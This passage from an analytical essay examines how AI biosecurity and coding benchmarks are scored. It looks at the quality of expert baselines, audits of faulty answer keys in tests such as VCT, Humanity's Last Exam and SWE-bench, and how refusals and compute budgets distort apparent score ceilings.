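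Each answer key in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) reflects what a few virologists agreed on after review. SecureBio's explanation of the result is that individual virologists were worse than expected at finding this consensus, while the leading models were good at it because their training data contains the views of a great many specialists. If so, a model's answer is closer to the pooled opinion of many specialists than to the judgment of one.

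To estimate how much a panel could gain under VCT's marking rule, suppose each virologist judges 74% of statements correctly, their mistakes are independent, and the panel decides each statement by majority vote. On questions with five statements, ignoring faulty questions, panels of different sizes would score as follows.

| Virologists voting | Accuracy per statement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 22% |
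| 3 | 83% | 40% |
| 5 | 89% | 54% |
| 9 | 94% | 75% |

Five average virologists would therefore score slightly more than GPT-5.5. Real panels would gain less from voting, since specialists who trained on the same methods tend to share mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. On the other hand, if the panel members confer, the one person who has run the experiment can persuade the others. The true score for a panel of five is unknown, but it is very unlikely to be 22%.

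The best expert's score is less reliable when each person answers only a few questions, and SecureBio notes that its experts often take only a subset of a test. If 20 equally able virologists each answer ten questions, with a 22% chance of getting each one right, each score has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and the chance that at least one person scores 50% or more is above 60%. The top score in such a group is mostly luck. This luck favors the experts, which makes it more impressive that GPT-5.5 beat all of them, but it would be a mistake to treat the best virologist's score as the level an outstanding virologist reaches.

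The score of a panel with plenty of time comes closer than any other human score to measuring the ceiling. If the panel still disagrees with the answer key after discussion, the key may be wrong.

### How a baseline comes out too low or too high

AI companies put a lot of effort into eliciting a model's full ability, and human experts need elicitation too. A baseline comes out too low when the experts answer outside their specialty, hurry, or have little reason to try hard. SecureBio addressed the first problem by matching questions to specialties. The time limit of fifteen to thirty minutes is harder to judge. It is generous for an exam question, but a virologist with a failed experiment would normally take longer and ask colleagues for help. The SecureBio virologist who wrote up the results describes doing this as a doctoral student, going to several colleagues with pictures of cells and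 pages of the lab notebook. The VCT baseline excludes such help, so it measures virologists without one of the main resources they use at work.

Giving each person only a few questions makes individual scores noisy, though it doesn't by itself lower the average. It may also leave people too little practice with an unusual format. Someone who is new to select-all marking has to learn how cautious to be, which is hard to do from a few questions without feedback.

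A baseline is too high when the participants are better than the specialists they represent, get an easier version of the test, or have resources that the model lacks. VCT's virologists had two such advantages. They answered only questions in areas they had chosen, while the models answered every question. They could also search the web, whereas the models in some comparisons, such as Reflection AI's, had to answer in a single turn without tools. It is unknown whether these advantages outweigh the short time limit and the ban on consulting colleagues.

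A score above an expert baseline can mislead when the experts worked under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues report that amateurs with access to language models scored 27.7% on VCT, above the experts' 22.2% (SecureBio gives 22.1%, a negligible difference). But the amateurs had up to 90 minutes per task, three to six times as long as the experts had. Their gain over amateurs without access is unaffected, since both groups had the same time limit. The extra time does weaken the claim that they outperformed experts, because nobody knows what virologists would score with 90 minutes.

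Human baselines also depend on the version of the test. OpenAI's model card lists a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio on which the human average was 40%, nearly twice the average on VCT. The card doesn't explain the difference. A change in format could account for all of it, since a person who judges 74% of statements correctly would score about 22% if each question required five correct judgments and 41% if it required three.

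### Three human scores for one set of protocols

Human scores on ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench questions on how to repair a faulty laboratory protocol, are 79%, 54% and 42%. All three are correct, but they measure different things.

The 79% comes from the original multiple-choice format. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes it as the accuracy of human experts with internet access. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests a system for working with imperfect protocols on the 108 public questions, reports that people answered 91% of the questions and got 87% of those right, which gives 79% overall. The score counts the unanswered 9% as failures. Guessing on those would have added about two points if each question had four options.

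The other two scores come from OpenAI, which converted 108 of the multiple-choice questions to short-answer ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took this version. The median scientist scored 42%. The 54% is a "consensus" baseline, but it is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the scientists conferred or someone combined their separate answers afterwards.

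Comparing 79% with 54% therefore understates how much harder the new format was, because 79% is a score for single people and 54% is for a pooled answer. For a single scientist, the drop was about 37 points, from 79% to 42%. Guessing explains only part of this drop, since a person who knows the answer to 42% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 57%. The other 22 points presumably come from seeing the options, since it is easier to recognise the right repair in a list than to think of it. Some of the gap may also reflect differences in the people tested and their working conditions.

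The change of format also affected how models compared with experts. On the multiple-choice version, AI Frontiers reports 78% for o3 and 79% for the experts. On the short-answer version, o3 scored highest of the models OpenAI tested but still below the median scientist. Both versions used the same protocols and errors, so a reader who saw only one of these results would have misjudged how o3 compared with a laboratory scientist.

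Later models' scores show that the consensus score was also far below the ceiling. xAI reports 87.0% for Grok 4.5 and 79.6% for Grok 4.6 on an open-ended ProtocolQA. If this is OpenAI's version and the marking is equally strict, a test-taker who answers correctly can score at least about 87%, minus any points Grok 4.5 earned by matching errors in the answer key. That is 33 points above the 19 scientists' consensus score. But the two versions may differ, since xAI's requires identifying the single most important mistake in a protocol, while OpenAI's requires explaining how to fix the procedure.

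Models have passed human level on LAB-Bench's cloning scenarios, a set of tasks about planning how to copy and assemble DNA. But Laurent and colleagues, who made the benchmark, caution that the human evaluation for those tasks had known weaknesses.

### Standards for human baselines

Readers can weigh such differences only if developers report them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which they drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. For a human baseline, the standard asks for:

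- the number of participants, their qualifications and fields, and how the testers recruited them;
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any difference between their test and the model's (for example, if people answered only questions in their specialty);
- the time allowed and the time people actually took, the resources they could use, and how the testers motivated them.

A developer that gives no human baseline should explain why and offer some other way to interpret the score. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly elicited human sample can produce an artificially low baseline, which would make a model look more dangerous than it is. They draw much of their advice from a 2025 paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues, including the points that small samples give noisy baselines, that testers should ideally calculate the sample size they need in advance, and that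 testers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the comparison less direct.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks for AI agents, comes close to meeting McCaslin and colleagues' standard. The researchers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python programming, and they checked résumés. Each person had up to five hours for a task and received $200 for finishing it. The researchers told participants not to use AI, monitored screenshots, and compared the submissions with answers that AI models had written. That comparison matters more every year, because a baseline that contains AI answers doesn't measure human performance alone. The flat fee is a weaker part of the design because it rewards finishing regardless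 of quality. Someone who does a task badly in one hour earns five times as much per hour as someone who uses all five. The standard's worked example adds bonuses for high scores.

OpenAI's description of the ProtocolQA baseline gives the number of scientists and their qualifications, but not the time limit, permitted resources or pay. OpenAI's newer short-answer test, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for models. Twelve experts took the test, so the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and the threshold depends on how one or two people happened to do.

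Such gaps are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that many of the recommended details were included inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. Reporting is no better outside safety testing. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Forty-nine had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

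### Why experts are still a relevant mark

A company deciding on safeguards wants to know whether its model gives amateurs help that used to require a specialist. The specialist's score is a natural reference point for that decision, and the highest achievable score hardly matters. Faulty questions also have little effect on the comparison, because they lower the specialist's and the model's scores alike, unless the model has learned to reproduce errors in the answer key.

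Specialists outperform amateurs on these tests, as they must for an expert baseline to be meaningful. Without language models, Zhang and colleagues' amateurs scored 5.1% on VCT, compared with 22% for virologists, even though the amateurs had the internet and much more time. The virologists' score therefore reflects knowledge that an amateur can't simply look up, and a model that reaches that score can supply some of that knowledge.

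AI Frontiers argues that real virologists have enough skill to cause serious harm, yet a company that sets its threshold for concern above experts' scores would class them as "not concerning enough". xAI may have done this with Grok 4.6. It uses VCT as one of its safety-threshold tests and reports that the model is below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses). From this it concludes that the model offers only limited practical help to someone already trained. But the model's score of 67.4% is about three times the virologists' average. If xAI's VCT threshold is above 67.4%, the average virologist would fall far below it and be classed as harmless.

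An expert baseline also stays fixed when new models are released. McCaslin and colleagues point out that if developers compare a new model only with other models, each release raises the standard for the next, and developers can miss a worrying absolute level of ability. All 13 openly available models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48% and 61% on HPCT, so none stands out. Only a comparison with the experts, who scored 31%, shows that the whole group performs at a level that used to require a specialist.

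The main objection is that a specialist does more than answer questions. A virologist in the lab notices that something has gone wrong, knows which details matter, and can take over the pipetting. VCT's questions already include a description of the problem and the relevant details. SecureBio concedes that asking such a detailed question takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials and the same AI models can help a beginner get far enough to run into the problems VCT asks about. That is plausible, but VCT doesn't test whether beginners can get that far.

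The weaknesses of the baseline also matter more for this purpose than for finding the ceiling. If virologists would have scored 50% with a full day and their colleagues' advice, GPT-5.5 would be about as good an adviser as a well-staffed laboratory, rather than far better than any virologist. That would still be an enormous gain for an amateur with no laboratory to ask, but it might be close to no gain for a state weapons programme that already employs such experts.

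The right comparison depends on whom the model would be replacing. For Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, an average specialist working alone is a reasonable stand-in for the help that a would-be attacker lacks. For CB-2, where the model would replace rare experts, it should be compared with the best people in the field, preferably working together and with time to think. World Class Biology aims to test that level of knowledge, but its human baseline is the average score of individual biologists with doctorates, which is less than 14%. A model that beats this baseline may still fall well short of what a team of top experts could do.

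## Audits of questions and answer keys

To find out how many of a test's questions are faulty, specialists have to audit a sample of the questions and their answer keys. An expert baseline doesn't provide this information.

### How an audit works

The auditors should draw the sample at random from the whole test. If they take only the questions that models most often get wrong, the error rate they find applies only to hard questions. Specialists who had no part in writing or reviewing the test then answer the sampled questions without seeing the key. Someone who first reads the keyed answer and a fluent explanation of it tends to look for reasons it is right and may never think of a better answer.

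A specialist who disagrees with the key may be wrong, so other specialists then adjudicate. They compare the two answers and the reasons for each, preferably without knowing which came from the key, and decide whether the question is sound. Suppose 10% of a test's questions are faulty, and a lone specialist disputes the key on 90% of those but also on 15% of the sound ones. The specialist then disputes 22.5% of the questions, and the key is right in more than half of these cases. The problem is far worse on VCT, where virologists matched the key only 22% of the time. A raw disagreement rate of 78% is almost no evidence about the keys, so an audit would depend almost entirely on adjudication.

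The auditors then calculate a confidence interval for the share of faulty questions. If they check 50 questions and find five faulty, the best estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. If a test-taker who answers correctly gets no points on faulty questions, their highest possible score could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. To narrow the interval to about three points either way, auditors would have to check roughly 175 of VCT's 322 questions. If two specialists each spent an hour on every question checked, the total would be about nine weeks of full-time work for one person, a small effort for a test that companies cite when they decide on safeguards.

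This interval accounts only for chance in which questions the auditors sampled, not for disagreement about what counts as a fault, which can matter more.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Two groups have published error rates for the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a public set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. HLE isn't a dangerous-capability evaluation, and its rules exclude questions about weapons of mass destruction. But specialists wrote its biology and chemistry questions much as they write questions for safety tests.

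Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), competing for $500,000 in prizes and for co-authorship of the paper. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the submissions, but they didn't have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench, checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used independent specialists and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the keyed answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. A LessWrong post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), quotes FutureHouse's figure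 of 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points, and some of its examples. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer was oganesson, an element of which laboratories have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases omit it.

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. Before release, they had run two audits of 300 questions each, in which question writers could answer the reviewers' objections. After the first audit, they removed or rewrote questions with similar problems, and they estimated the final expert disagreement rate for the public set at 15.4%. If that figure comes from the second sample alone, its 95% interval is about 12% to 20%. They then ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions to test FutureHouse's claim.

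| | FutureHouse | Phan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 321 in chemistry and biology, text only | A subset in biology, chemistry and health |
| Who checked | A literature-searching agent and specialists | Several specialists, with a rebuttal from the question's writer |
| What counted as a fault | Published evidence directly conflicts with the answer | Experts still disagree with the answer after the review |
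| Result | 29% | About 18% |

Phan and colleagues also calculated that their own review would have flagged 25% of questions, rather than 18%, if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag one. So about seven of the eleven percentage points between the two results may come from the rule for handling dissent, and the remaining four are close to FutureHouse's margin of error.

Audits benefit from several reviewers and a rebuttal. In some cases only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, so a conflict with the literature doesn't prove the answer wrong. About a quarter of HLE's questions are multiple-choice, and some of their writers wanted only the most plausible option, which a well-informed test-taker can often find even if no option is strictly correct.

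But writers who stand to gain money and co-authorship aren't neutral judges of their own questions. And even if a contributor's unpublished experiments support an answer, a perfectly able test-taker will lose the point when the published evidence supports a different one, which lowers the test's ceiling. FutureHouse's figure probably overstates the number of wrong answers, but 18% may understate the number of questions that an able test-taker would lose.

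FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its written explanation separately, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

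Many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores, so it doesn't follow that 73% of HLE is faulty. The models' scores allow a better estimate. Seven models gained 8 to 12 points from the revisions on the full text-only set, and they gained 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer the experts had changed. Dividing each model's first gain by its second gives 24% to 29%, so the experts had changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only set. The share of faulty questions could be lower, because some of those changes only tidied up notation, or higher, because the uncertain questions may contain more faults.

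Zhai and colleagues found wrong or otherwise invalid answers in 38% of the biology and medicine questions that failed their first check. If questions in these subjects failed that check as often as those in the rest of the test, about 28% of all biology and medicine questions had invalid answers, which is close to FutureHouse's result.

### Why selecting hard questions concentrates faults

FutureHouse blamed the error rate on how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had selected questions. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. An exact-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong.

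Take 1,000 draft questions, of which 5% are faulty. A model answers 80% of the sound ones correctly and matches the key on 10% of the faulty ones. The test makers keep only the questions the model fails. Of the 950 sound questions they keep 190, and of the 50 faulty ones they keep 45. The kept set has 235 questions, and 19% of them are faulty. In general, if e is the share of faulty drafts, a the share of sound questions the model gets right and m the share of faulty keys it matches, then:

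Faulty share after filtering = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

Stronger filtering models leave a larger share of faulty questions in the test. The share is 49% when the model solves 95% of the sound drafts, and under 6% when it solves 20%. Test makers who remove every question the newest model can solve may therefore end up with a test in which about half the questions are faulty, even if their specialists made few mistakes. The audit has to come after the filtering, because an audit of the drafts won't reveal this problem.

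HLE's numbers are close to those in the example. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper in *Nature*, reports more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers reduced these to 6,000 candidates, and the public set has 2,500. Since fewer than one attempt in five got through, a fault rate of only 3.5% among the attempts would have become about 17% after the filter. The calculation is rough because contributors could rework a question and try again, and the human reviewers must have removed some faults afterwards. Still, it shows that HLE's error rate could arise without careless contributors.

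The corrected version gives some further support to the idea that wrong keys let easy questions through the filter. If they did, models should do better on those questions, once repaired, than on the rest. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the repaired questions and 43% on the whole corrected set, and the other six models also did better on the repaired ones. However, the people who repaired the questions could see models' answers and may have leaned towards them when writing the new keys, which could also explain the higher scores.

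### Checking only the answers marked wrong

Faults are most common among the questions that a strong model fails, so auditors can save a lot of time by checking only those. This works well for finding questions to repair, but rescoring the model afterwards gives a misleading score, because the auditors never find the questions on which the model gained a point by matching a wrong answer in the key.

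Suppose a test has 100 questions, ten of them with wrong keys, and a model answers as follows.

| Type of question and answer | Number | Points on the original key | Points after checking only "wrong" answers | Points after checking all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right key, model correct | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Right key, model incorrect | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong key, model gives the true answer | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
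| Wrong key, model matches it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong key, model gives another incorrect answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **100** | **68** | **74** | **71** |

The one-sided audit raises the model's score by six points when it should rise by three. Mistakes by the auditors can raise the score further, but they can't take away a point the model already has. If the model's arguments persuade the auditors to wrongly accept its answers to two of the 25 questions it really failed, the score rises to 76.

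Checking only the answers marked wrong also distorts the estimate of the fault rate. The auditors check 32 questions and find seven of the ten wrong keys. Reporting this as 7 in 32 puts the rate at 22%, and reporting it as 7 in 100 puts it at 7%, but the true rate is 10%. A developer who applies the 22% to the whole test will put the ceiling at 78% and think that a model with a corrected score of 74% has almost reached it, when the model has failed more than a quarter of the sound questions. Auditors can avoid this error by also checking a random sample of the answers marked right.

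*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a small study of statistics exams, tested several models on 73 multiple-choice questions and rechecked the answer key only where at most one model had matched it. It found two wrong keys, both in a school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. This method couldn't find a wrong key that two or more models had matched, which can easily happen when models share a misconception.

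### Broken tasks and graders

In an agent task, the software environment and the grading program take the place of the answer key. A commenter on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes a study of such tests by Zhu and colleagues (2025), which lists several faults with large effects. On KernelBench, where models write low-level code for graphics chips, the grader tried too few unusual inputs and accepted code that didn't work in every case. This inflated the measured rate of correct code by about 31%. On OSWorld, where models operate a desktop computer, websites had changed since the test's release and the grader could no longer find what it was meant to check. This made scores in the Chrome browser section 28% too low.

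A grader that rejects good work can make a dangerous model look harmless, while a lenient grader makes a model look more capable than it is and hides the difference between a model that does the whole task and one that does half of it. Zhu and colleagues also found leniency in CVE-Bench, a security test that asks agents to exploit known software flaws. Applying their checklist to it reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33%. A sound task that depends on live websites can also become faulty with no change to the test itself, as happened in OSWorld, so audits of such tasks go out of date.

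The most detailed audits of agent tasks concern SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI used to track progress in autonomous software engineering, one of the abilities its safety policy covers. In each task, the model writes a fix for a reported problem in an open-source program, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The original SWE-bench had many unfair tasks, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

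OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or faulty tasks were limiting progress. It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required implementation details that the task description didn't mention, such as a specific name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

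Eighty-two tasks are 16.4% of the set, so if none of them could be passed, no model could score above 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a detail that the hidden tests required and that came from the program's later release notes. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, all three could reproduce the original fixes or the exact wording of some task descriptions, so they had evidently seen some of the material in training.

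Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points. If a model that scored 80.9% had gained that much from faulty tasks, it would have solved about 89% of the 418 others, leaving about 45 unsolved. A model can therefore have more valid tasks left to solve than the gap between its score and the ceiling suggests. OpenAI was right to drop the test as a measure of progress, since a higher score could come from better programming or from better memory of the answers.

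OpenAI also didn't check the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, where most of the tests that accept incomplete fixes would be. The figure of 16.4% is therefore a minimum, and it is high for tasks that had each already passed three expert reviewers.

### When models help with the audit

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI did much of the work. An automatic filter checked the tasks and the models' attempts and flagged 286 of the tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found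 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%.

If no model could pass a broken task, these figures would put the ceiling between 66% and 73%, well below the best score of 80.3%. Part of the gap arises because some broken tasks have lenient tests, which a good model can still pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If those tasks aren't counted as broken, the ceiling implied by the engineers' count rises to about 75%, still below the best score. So either models also pass some of the other broken tasks, by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original fix, or the engineers were too strict. They saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, which may have led them to expect faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have tested this.

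Models make an audit much cheaper and can follow up more leads than a specialist has time for, but they may share the key's mistakes. One HLE question asks how long a single-dose glass ampoule remains usable after opening, and the key says one hour. FutureHouse concluded that the one-hour rule applies to a different kind of container and that the contents of an ampoule must be used immediately. It traced the likely source of the error to a misleading slide on a government website. It also found that AI research tools often give the same wrong answer, so an audit that relied on them would probably have confirmed the key.

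Auditors can also introduce new errors if they change answer keys to match a model's answers. A later model from the same family will tend to give the same answers, which will raise its score even if it is no more capable. Auditors should therefore use models to find suspicious questions and leave the decisions to people. They should also use models from different developers than the model under test.

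Audits that use models to flag faulty questions also need to estimate how many faults the models missed. Suppose a model flags 60 of a test's 322 questions and specialists confirm that 30 of them are faulty. Those 30 make up 9% of the test. The specialists then check a random 40 of the 262 unflagged questions and find two more faults. At that rate, about 13 of the unflagged questions are faulty, which raises the estimate for the whole test to 43 questions, or 13%.

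### Criticism of BioMysteryBench

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* presents a biology test meant to measure whether models can solve open-ended research problems with messy data. Outsiders can read the questions after a short application. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* says the test has 99 questions, all written by specialists.

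In June 2026, an anonymous biologist attacked the test in a guest post, Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist describes problems with six questions:

- One asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in it are mouse genes.
- One asks which sample contains a certain contaminating microbe. The genetic data for the keyed sample match a different organism and show no trace of that microbe.
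- One asks for the position of an inserted piece of DNA, which a correct solver could report as either of two neighbouring numbers.
- One asks for a complete species name, and the key gives a name that the official database doesn't treat as a species.
- Two ask the model to sort or pick out numbered samples, and the keyed answers simply follow the numbering. OpenAI's coding agent Codex gave different answers to both.

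The first four are specific enough for anyone with the data to check, and they are real faults if the biologist has described them correctly. The case against the last two is weaker. The biologist did not have a specialist judge whether Codex or the key was right, and Codex may have been wrong. But if the key is right, the questions have a different flaw, because a model could answer correctly by noticing that the samples are in order.

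If six of the 99 questions are faulty, the fault rate is at least 6%. The post can't support an estimate beyond that minimum because the biologist didn't choose questions at random and spent about an hour on the first look. The biologist also concedes that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. The post is a polemic against Anthropic's views on regulation, and its sponsor, Mechanize, builds evaluations for AI companies, but neither fact affects whether a factual criticism, such as that a dataset contains mouse genes, is correct.

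The biologist argues that Anthropic's unpublished biosecurity tests therefore deserve less trust. The doubts about the public test are weak evidence about the company's standards of checking, because different people may have written the unpublished tests and reviewed them differently. More importantly, one reader could raise doubts about the public test in an hour, but nobody outside the company can examine the unpublished tests, which influence decisions about safeguards.

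### What VCT's review establishes

For VCT, one of those tests, SecureBio kept 322 of more than 500 submitted questions after expert review, editing and testing on non-experts. Anonymity between writers and reviewers protects against deference and grudges, but it doesn't hide the answer key from reviewers. SecureBio doesn't say in its account whether reviewers answered the questions before they saw the key.

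This process shows that at least a few virologists accepted each answer, and it must have removed many bad questions. It doesn't show how many remain, because that depends on how many questions were faulty at the start and what share of those the reviewers missed. Suppose 75 of 500 submissions were faulty. If reviewers repaired or removed 70% of them, about 22 would remain, or 7% of the final test. If they caught only 40%, 45 would remain, or 14%, and an outsider couldn't tell from the review which had happened.

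The test with non-experts also raises the share of faulty questions somewhat, because a web search seldom leads to the answer given in a wrong key. The effect is much smaller than on HLE. SecureBio kept about 64% of the submissions, so even if every question it dropped was sound, the share of faulty questions could have grown by only a little more than half.

SecureBio's description of VCT gives no error rate for the final questions. It mentions a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and presents them as a sign that expert knowledge may stop being a reliable standard. An auditor would want to check those questions first, but checking only those would be another one-sided audit.

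Error rates in other tests are a rough guide to VCT's. SWE-bench Verified had three reviewers per task, yet at least 16% of its tasks were faulty. HLE had a much lighter review, and probably 15% to 30% of its questions were faulty. VCT didn't select questions for defeating models, which should make its rate lower, but under its select-all marking, one wrong mark in the key spoils a whole question. A rate of 10% to 20% wouldn't be surprising. That would put the ceiling between 80% and 90%, well above the best reported scores. This is only a guess, and an audit could easily overturn it.

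The newer version of VCT may have fewer faults. According to Reflection AI, 172 of the newer version's 279 questions need images, which leaves 107 that don't. The original had 221 questions with images and 101 without. Since the number without images rose, SecureBio must have added or rewritten some questions as well as dropping others, but the counts don't show whether it was correcting faults, replacing leaked questions or changing the test's coverage.

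SecureBio is in the best position to run a proper audit, and it could start with the answers it already has from the virologists who set the expert baseline. If several of them chose the same answer and the key gives a different one, the question is worth adjudicating. An outside audit would need SecureBio's cooperation because, under its rules for model assessments, it keeps some questions entirely to itself and doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests. To guard against leaks, SecureBio could show the keys only to a few independent virologists under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the fault rate. It already promises to publish corrections to its reports.

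Until someone publishes such a rate, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as many models' scores plateauing well below 100%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* links this plateau to saturation and errors in the underlying data.

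## Patterns in the scores of many models

As models improve, they come closer to solving all of a test's sound questions, and their scores approach the effective ceiling. Someone who can't see the questions can therefore estimate this ceiling from the score at which successive models stop improving. If models from several developers stop at about the same score while they keep improving on other tests, faulty questions are a natural explanation, since all the models answered the same questions.

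Justen's 2025 paper *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that scores levelled off well below 100% on PubMedQA, which asks about the abstracts of medical papers, and on the biology parts of WMDP and of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Over the same period, scores on VCT rose more than fourfold. The models were evidently still getting better at biology, so a general halt in progress can't explain the plateaus.

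Scores can level off below 100% because some questions are faulty or because all the models lack a skill the test requires. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions are faulty and earn nobody any points. Four successive models that solve 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the sound questions will score 48%, 64%, 72% and 76%. Anyone who plots these scores will see the gains shrink and correctly put the ceiling near 80%. Now suppose all 100 questions are sound, but 20 of them require reading microscope images, which none of the four models can do. The scores will be the same, but the estimated ceiling will be wrong, because the first model that can read the images will score above 80%.

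Identifying a plateau requires scores from many models on the same test. In a 2025 survey of eight developers, Ho and Berg found few such scores outside the public question sets. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg knew of nothing that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published about whether they tested for biological risk. Outsiders rarely learned how one company's model did on another company's test, so only the owner of a private test could tell whether scores on it had stalled.

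Ho and Berg plotted scores on 11 public biology and chemistry tests, partly from Justen's data. Models were below most of the expert baselines in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later. Ho and Berg describe the models more generously than Justen does, as rapidly approaching a perfect score on most of these tests, with VCT as the main exception.

SecureBio now publishes all its scores on a dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years of models. The leading models' scores are still rising, and each new record raises the lowest plausible value for the ceiling.

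### False plateaus

Refusals are the easiest cause of a false plateau to detect. In its April 2026 assessment, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human-pathogen test HPCT and over half of the molecular biology test MBCT. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT, while GPT-5.5 refused almost none of it. Developers have tended to strengthen their biological safeguards at around the same time, so refusals can lower the scores of several companies' models at once and look like a ceiling.

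SecureBio corrects for refusals by also scoring models only on the questions they answered. The table shows how much this changes scores on World Class Biology. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each refused about 16% of the questions on this test, and GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. The last column is an estimate based on these refusal rates. GPT-5.5 has a range in both columns because its published score of 53.2% could cover either all questions or only those it answered.

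| Model | Score on questions answered | Score with refusals counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | about 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% | about 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53–56% | 51–53% |

Scores appear to level off in the middle column but improve in the last. The middle column is the better guide to what the models know, but it is also biased. Models probably refuse the most sensitive questions, and if those are also the hardest, the corrected score is based on easier questions. For Claude Opus 4 on HPCT, the corrected score covers less than a tenth of the questions.

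It can also be unclear what counts as a refusal. On SecureBio's agent tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined and then submitted a partly correct answer. On one task, it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned points. Removing all those runs would hide some of the model's ability, and marking them as failures would hide more.

A small computing budget can also lower scores. GPT-5.2 Pro, a version of GPT-5.2 that spends more computation on each answer, scored 63.2% on the World Class Biology questions it answered, seven points above the standard version. Its margin of error was 3.8 points, so the gap isn't certain, but it suggests that the scores of 56% and 57% were not close to the test's ceiling. Evaluators can check this by raising the budget and seeing whether the score changes. In agent tasks, the software around the model also affects scores. SecureBio noticed that GPT-5.5 sometimes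 lost points through simple errors, such as wrong indentation in a script, that have little to do with its knowledge of biology.

A weakness that all current models share is harder to detect, because a bigger budget won't raise the scores and every developer's model will level off at the same score. Reading images could plausibly be such a weakness on VCT, since more than two-thirds of its questions include an image. SecureBio reports scores on the text-only questions separately, which allows a partial check.

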